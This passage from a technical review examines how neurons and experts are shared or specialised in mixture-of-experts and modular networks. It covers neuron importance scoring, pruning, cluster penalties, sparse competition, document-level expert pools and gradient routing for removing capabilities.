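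The descriptions still give a good idea of how mixed an expert can be. One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on words about bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Predicting when an expert is selected also takes many features. In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers limited to one active feature per token scored 0.28, while those allowed 128 scored 0.79.

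### Scoring neurons inside experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation among the neurons inside experts. A neuron in an MoE model can have a high activation and still contribute little if the router gives its expert a small gate. They therefore score neuron i of expert e on a set of texts by

$$I_i^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

where t runs over the tokens, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, $p^e(t)$ is the expert's gate (zero if the expert isn't selected) and $w_i^e$ holds the neuron's output weights. Suppose a neuron's output weights have length 3 and its activation is 2 on two tokens, with gates of 0.5 and 0.1. The contributions before the output weights are 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is √(1.0² + 0.2²) × 3 = 3.06. This measures how much the neuron writes to the residual stream, which isn't the same as its effect on the answer.

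The researchers scored the neurons of six models on nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-form texts and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free-form texts. For each group, they listed the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer. The table gives the overlap between two lists as a fraction of one list, and the overlap expected by chance is 6.25 percent.

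| Model | Two samples of one group | Two different groups | Two groups if each expert ranked its neurons the same way for both | Neurons on no other group's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 30% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 49% | 40% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 40% | 28% |

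The third overlap column shows how much two groups would overlap if routing alone explained the difference between them. For example, an expert might have 1,000 neurons, with 100 on the mathematics list and 60 on the medicine list. If its neurons ranked in the same order for both subjects, all 60 medical neurons would also be on the mathematics list. If the lists were random, about six would be. The observed overlaps are well below what identical rankings would give but above what random choice within experts would give, so two subjects that use the same expert rely on partly different neurons inside it, and some neurons matter for both.

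Vocabulary explains only part of the difference between subjects. Between 6 and 11 kinds of token occurred in every group and every sample. When the researchers scored neurons on only these tokens, the overlap between groups rose, from 24 to 48 percent in OLMoE. But the gap between the overlap within a group and the overlap between groups kept 74 to 91 percent of its size. Different neurons therefore matter for the same common token in a medical text and in a mathematical one.

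Between 60 and 72 percent of the listed neurons are important for more than one group, because they are on more than one list. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a neuron on one list is also on 1.3 of the other eight on average. Some of these overlaps are between two formats of the same subject, such as medical questions and medical articles, so the share of neurons that are important for different subjects is smaller.

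### Why the router prefers some experts for a subject

Zhou and colleagues then used only the neurons that were on a single list. An expert is enriched for medicine if medical neurons make up a larger share of these neurons in the expert than in the whole layer. For example, if medical neurons are half of the single-list neurons in an expert but a tenth of those in the layer, the enrichment is 5. Each group was significantly enriched in 13 to 23 percent of the experts, and those experts held 66 to 83 percent of the group's single-list neurons. With nine groups, the average expert is enriched for between one and two of them.

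Enriched experts also receive a larger share of their own group's tokens on new texts. The median rank correlation between enrichment and this share was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. But part of this correlation comes from the score itself, which sums contributions over all tokens, so neurons in an expert that receives many medical tokens have more chances to earn a high medical score. Correcting for the number of tokens lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38, a fairer estimate of how closely an expert's neurons match the tokens the router sends it.

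To check that the listed neurons matter, the researchers set the top 10 percent for one group to zero. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4 percent in all six models, while removing a random 10 percent lowered scores on any test by at most 15.9 points. But they tested each altered model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed, so we can't tell whether removing the code neurons would also have lowered scores on medical tests. The top 10 percent may include general-purpose neurons.

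### Changes during training and the effect of pruning

This specialisation keeps changing for a long time during training. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE during pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The ranking of whole experts by importance was nearly constant from one version to the next, with a median correlation of 0.990, while the ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.939. Some of this difference is expected, because summing the scores of 1,024 neurons per expert averages out random changes. But neuron rankings also changed when routing hardly did. The researchers picked 240 cases in which at most 5 percent of the tokens shifted between experts while the neuron ranking changed clearly, and 209 of them met both conditions again on new texts.

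The small changes added up over pre-training, and the neuron rankings at the start and end had a correlation of only 0.34. Later training changed the rankings much less. Most of that change came in the first step after pre-training, when the model learns from examples of good answers, and the steps after that barely changed the rankings.

The neuron scores are also useful for making models smaller. The six models retained 91 to 98 percent of their performance on average when they kept only the 75 percent of neurons that were most important across all subjects. With a quarter removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, removing neurons gave a higher average score than removing whole experts (71.9 versus 69.0). With half removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing experts did better, with an average score of 60.8 versus 52.7 for the better of the two neuron methods.

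When a model keeps only half its neurons, keeping those useful for one subject can mean removing those useful for another. When the researchers used 11 groups of text to choose which half of Qwen3's neurons to keep, the model solved 0.6 percent of the problems on one programming test. When they used only the five groups of free-form text, it solved 63.4 percent. The neurons that served the programming tasks were evidently not the ones that ranked highest over all 11 groups.

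### How the three accounts fit together

All three descriptions could be true of a single expert. Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons, of which 60 matter for medicine, 40 for code and 10 for both. Because more of its neurons matter for medicine, the router sends it somewhat more medical text than other text, as Zhou and colleagues found. The features that predict its selection might include injuries, drug names and programming symbols, as in *RouterInterp*. If its largest outputs happen to occur at the ends of drug names, Herbst and colleagues' method would label it a specialist in pharmaceutical suffixes.

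A mixed expert can also have monosemantic neurons. The 60 medical neurons could each respond to one concept while the router still sends unrelated text to the expert. The expert would then be shared, even though many of its neurons are not. *RouterInterp* makes this distinction when it compares its results with the toy model, which measures how an expert stores its features but does not measure whether those features belong together.

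It is unclear whether the neurons that matter for several groups do the same job for each, respond to unrelated concepts or serve every token. For example, a neuron that detects closing brackets would be listed as important for both code and mathematics but could still be monosemantic. Copying a neuron's activation from a mathematical text into a program, as in the reuse test described earlier, could show whether it does the same job in both.

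## Can training control which units are shared?

In the models described so far, overlap between modules was a by-product of ordinary training. Researchers can test whether this sharing was necessary by training a network to keep its modules separate, or to share units only between chosen modules. Much of the sharing is unnecessary, since accuracy often falls by only one or two percentage points when modules are separated. The most successful methods control which inputs reach a unit or which examples update it, and they work much better than separating the connections alone.

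### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into equal clusters and paired the clusters up. They then rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside the pairs:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

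C is the share of the squared weights that lie within clusters, and λ sets the strength of the reward. If two clusters each have one internal weight of 3, and the two weights between them are both 1, C is 18/20 = 0.9. The division into clusters is arbitrary, so the first cluster might be the first quarter of the neurons.

In Pythia-70m, a small language model, this training raised the C of four clusters from 0.24, about chance level (0.25), to 0.97 in two passes through the data. The clusters are less separate than one might expect from that score, because cross-connections outnumber internal ones by three to one and a typical cross-connection is still about a ninth as strong as an internal one. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, the halves specialised clearly only when almost no cross-connections remained.

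A one-layer transformer trained with the penalty still learned modular addition (adding with wraparound, as on a clock face) perfectly, even with completely separate clusters. But a Gemma model trained further on chemistry questions did worse with the penalty than without it.

In a small image classifier, the circuits for individual classes had 61 percent more parameters on average when the network was trained without the penalty. The penalized connections make up only about 1 percent of this network, so their removal can't directly explain the difference. Smaller circuits can overlap as much as large ones, so circuit size alone doesn't show whether the classes shared fewer units.

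To look for specialisation, Golechha and colleagues ran the network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off, and repeated this for each cluster. One cluster was enough to recognise trucks, and the network failed on trucks without it. But clusters also specialised by class in networks trained without the penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain the specialisation.

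They found no task specialisation in GPT-2 or Pythia, whether they trained the models with the penalty or just divided the neurons arbitrarily. A single cluster usually couldn't predict the next token alone. In GPT-2 trained with the penalty, on 80 percent of the examples, none of the four clusters could do so. The test is demanding, since a cluster could do one specialised job well and still need the others to predict a word. For another GPT-2 test, the paper's main text says that fewer clusters can solve a typical example alone after training with the penalty, while an appendix says that more can.

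The negative result is not very surprising, because the penalty contains no information about tasks. Four clusters that each contribute to every task satisfy it as well as four specialized clusters.

### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, split a layer into K modules without constraining the weights. For each image, only the module with the highest energy stays active, and the others output zero. A module's energy is the length of its activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared activations).

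A softmax also turns the energies into proportions q(x), which enter the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big(\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{x} H(q(x))}_{\text{uncertainty per image}} - \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{evenness of use}}\Big)$$

B is the number of images in a batch, q̄ is the average of their proportions, and H is the entropy, which is 0 when one module has all the weight and ln K when all modules have the same weight. With four modules, the bracket reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every image gives all its weight to one module and each module is used equally often. It is 0 if every image splits its weight evenly or if every image gives all its weight to the same module. The loss therefore falls only if the modules divide the images among them. Class labels affect only the ordinary task loss.

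They tested this on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with four modules in one late layer of a small network. They used mutual information, which has a maximum of 1.39 here, to measure how much an image's class reveals about which module wins.

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Cluster penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

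The modules matched classes far better than those trained with the cluster penalty, with about the same loss in accuracy. Two classes from the same broader category, such as dogs or vehicles, also shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

Ablation gives weaker support. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, then removed the modules one at a time. In the layer from the table, with competition, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the removed module's own classes and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. But the gap was 10.6 in the ordinary network, where the "modules" are arbitrary blocks of neurons, and 21.9 with the cluster penalty. In the next layer, the gap was largest with competition, at 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 and 13.9 for the other two networks. The cluster-penalty figures are hard to compare with the others because most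 classes in that network were assigned to only one or two of the four modules.

Another control shows that a module can match its classes without being independent. The researchers trained a network with the competition loss but left all modules active. The modules' energies still reflected the classes, but accuracy dropped when only the winning module ran, because each module had learned to rely on the others.

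### One pool of experts per document

The router in a mixture-of-experts model already makes experts compete for tokens, yet the top experts were still almost the same across exam subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tried to reduce this sharing without subject labels. During training, the router averages its proportions over all the tokens in a document and uses that average to pick a pool of experts. Each token's eight experts must then come from this pool. The pool size varies at random between documents, from 8 to all 127 routed experts, and one further expert always runs.

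Load balancing over small batches would work against these pools, so the researchers calculated the penalty for uneven use over a much larger set of documents. *RouterInterp* suggested a similar effect to explain why experts mix unrelated topics.

They then deleted all but the experts that the router used most for a given subject. With a quarter of the experts left, the model lost about 1 point on subject exams, while a standard model trained on the same data lost more than 10. With an eighth left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The full models score only about 42 percent on MMLU, so a 15-point loss leaves the standard model not far above guessing.

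Expert use also became more distinct across web pages from 24 topics. For most pairs of topics, the cosine similarity of expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in the new one, especially in later layers. This suggests that the heavy sharing of experts in standard models largely results from how they are trained. Related subjects may still share experts, since a small set that is sufficient for physics could also serve mathematics.

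### Experts modelled on brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, decided in advance what each module should do. They copied every layer of a pretrained language model four times and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, after four networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one copy per layer. Training has three stages:

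1. A language model labels each sentence in 3,055 worked answers with one of the four functions. The researchers train each expert on the sentences with its label.
2. They freeze the experts and train only the routers on the same examples.
3. They train the whole model on 939,000 general examples without labels.

The labelled examples made up about 0.3 percent of the total, but the specialisation largely survived the third stage. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised the scores. Some tasks in a broad set of reasoning problems depended on several experts, so labelling sentences by function didn't fully separate those tasks.

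Removing the language expert harmed performance on every test. This expert was consistently active in the early layers, whatever the subject, which makes it a general-purpose module. Training seems to have gathered much of the shared work into this expert without removing the need for that work.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that removing the least useful expert improves the model further. On two of the four benchmarks, they chose each task group's best result from removing one expert or none. A score chosen this way can't fall below the original, so part of the gain may be luck.

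### Sending updates to chosen units

Gradient routing controls which units learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's predictions unchanged during training and block some of the updates. For a layer with activations a, they compute

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where m is a mask of zeros and ones that depends on the training example, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to a, so all the units still contribute to the prediction. But the error can send updates back only through the units whose mask is 1.

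In one experiment, researchers wanted to remove a small language model's ability to predict children's stories about forests and trees, which made up 20 percent of the training data. They added extra neurons and directed the updates from selected words in those stories mainly to these neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

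When Cloud and colleagues had labelled only some of the forest stories, this method worked better than training a new model without the labelled stories. They explain this by absorption, in which the extra neurons also run on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the prediction error there, so the other neurons have less to learn. For comparison, they trained a model with one expert for the labelled stories and another for everything else. Deleting the first expert removed the ability only when every forest story had a label, because otherwise the second expert learned it from the unlabelled ones.

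Absorption can attract other abilities too. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons:

| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| The same, without the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
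| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The deletion damaged performance on ordinary text even more than on virology, so the chosen region also served general language, and its neurons were shared by the definition used here. Further training, with 32 steps on ordinary text and up to 20 steps on two virology examples, restored nearly all the performance on ordinary text and most of it on virology. A selective loss of about 0.15 remained, so the model gives the correct token in a virology text about 14 percent less probability than general damage alone would explain.

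A capability may also depend on units outside the chosen region. Deleting the region leaves those units intact, so the model may need only a few examples to relearn the rest of the capability. Virology, for instance, depends on general biology, which a model can learn from many unrouted texts. Deleting the biology units as well would impair harmless uses of biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same units, and argue only that routing can improve the trade-off.

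The experiment with children's stories also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, in proportion to the amount of routed data. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers wrote that the method "hurts performance a lot" in that setting and that masking parameters instead of activations works much better. A newer variant masks parameters so that examples from the target domain update only the parameters reserved for that domain.

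### Choosing which languages share neurons

Training can also preserve sharing where it helps. In *Neuron Specialization*, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) took a translation model for 30 languages and, for each direction, such as English to German, listed the most frequently active neurons in each layer until the list covered 95 percent of all activations. They then continued training with masks, so that each direction used only its listed neurons in the MLPs. All directions still shared the other weights.

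The lists overlapped more for related languages, including Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts. Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. Each list contained about 75 percent of a layer's neurons, so two random lists would have a Jaccard index of 0.60. Differences in overlap between pairs of languages are therefore more informative than the overlap itself.

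Translation quality rose by an average of 1.3 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that compares translations with human ones. Masks with randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. Adding separate modules for every pair of languages raised it by only 0.8 points, although this increased the number of parameters by 87 percent.

| Translation from English | Ordinary shared model | With language masks |
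|---|---|---|
| Languages with 5 million training sentences | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Languages with 100,000 training sentences | +8.2 | +9.8 |

The table shows the difference in BLEU from models trained on a single language pair, for five languages in each group. Sharing helps languages with little data and harms those with plenty, and the masks improved results for both groups. But this doesn't prove that the overlap between related languages caused the gain. A better control would give each language the neuron list of an unrelated language, which would keep the lists the same size and preserve the preference for active neurons.

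### What separation costs and where sharing returns

With all its experts available, the document-pool model scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests. It scored 57.9 against 59.7 on tests that require written answers, and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two models as matched, which is fair for most uses despite these small losses.

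Where the separation happens also matters. Rossigneux and Haroun placed the four competing modules in different fully connected layers of their image network:

| Layer with modules | Ordinary network | One module active | All modules active |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.8% | 57.2% | 47.0% |
| Second | 57.9% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Third | 58.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Second and third | 58.1% | 59.4% | 36.2% |

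Separation lowered accuracy only in the first layer. The researchers think that features there are still general, so choosing one module removes computation that many classes need. These are single training runs, and accuracy typically varies by about half a point between runs, so the small gains in later layers may be noise. (The text of the paper also gives the loss in the first layer as 3.0 points, not the 1.6 in the table.)

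As the last column shows, modules that never ran together during training interfere with each other when all of them are active. This problem would not appear in normal use. With modules in two layers, the interference reduced accuracy by more than a third.

The common computation also seems to stay in parts that the training doesn't separate. The image network's earlier layers still process every image. In the document-pool model, topics use more similar experts in the early layers than in the later ones. The attention layers and the expert that always runs are still available to every document.

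In the brain-inspired model, each expert has its own attention heads and MLP. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the MLPs and kept attention common to all experts, specialisation was less clear in some model sizes. Full separation means storing about four times as many weights, since every layer has four copies, even though each token uses only one. All four experts also start from the same pretrained layer, so they may keep duplicates of general skills such as grammar.
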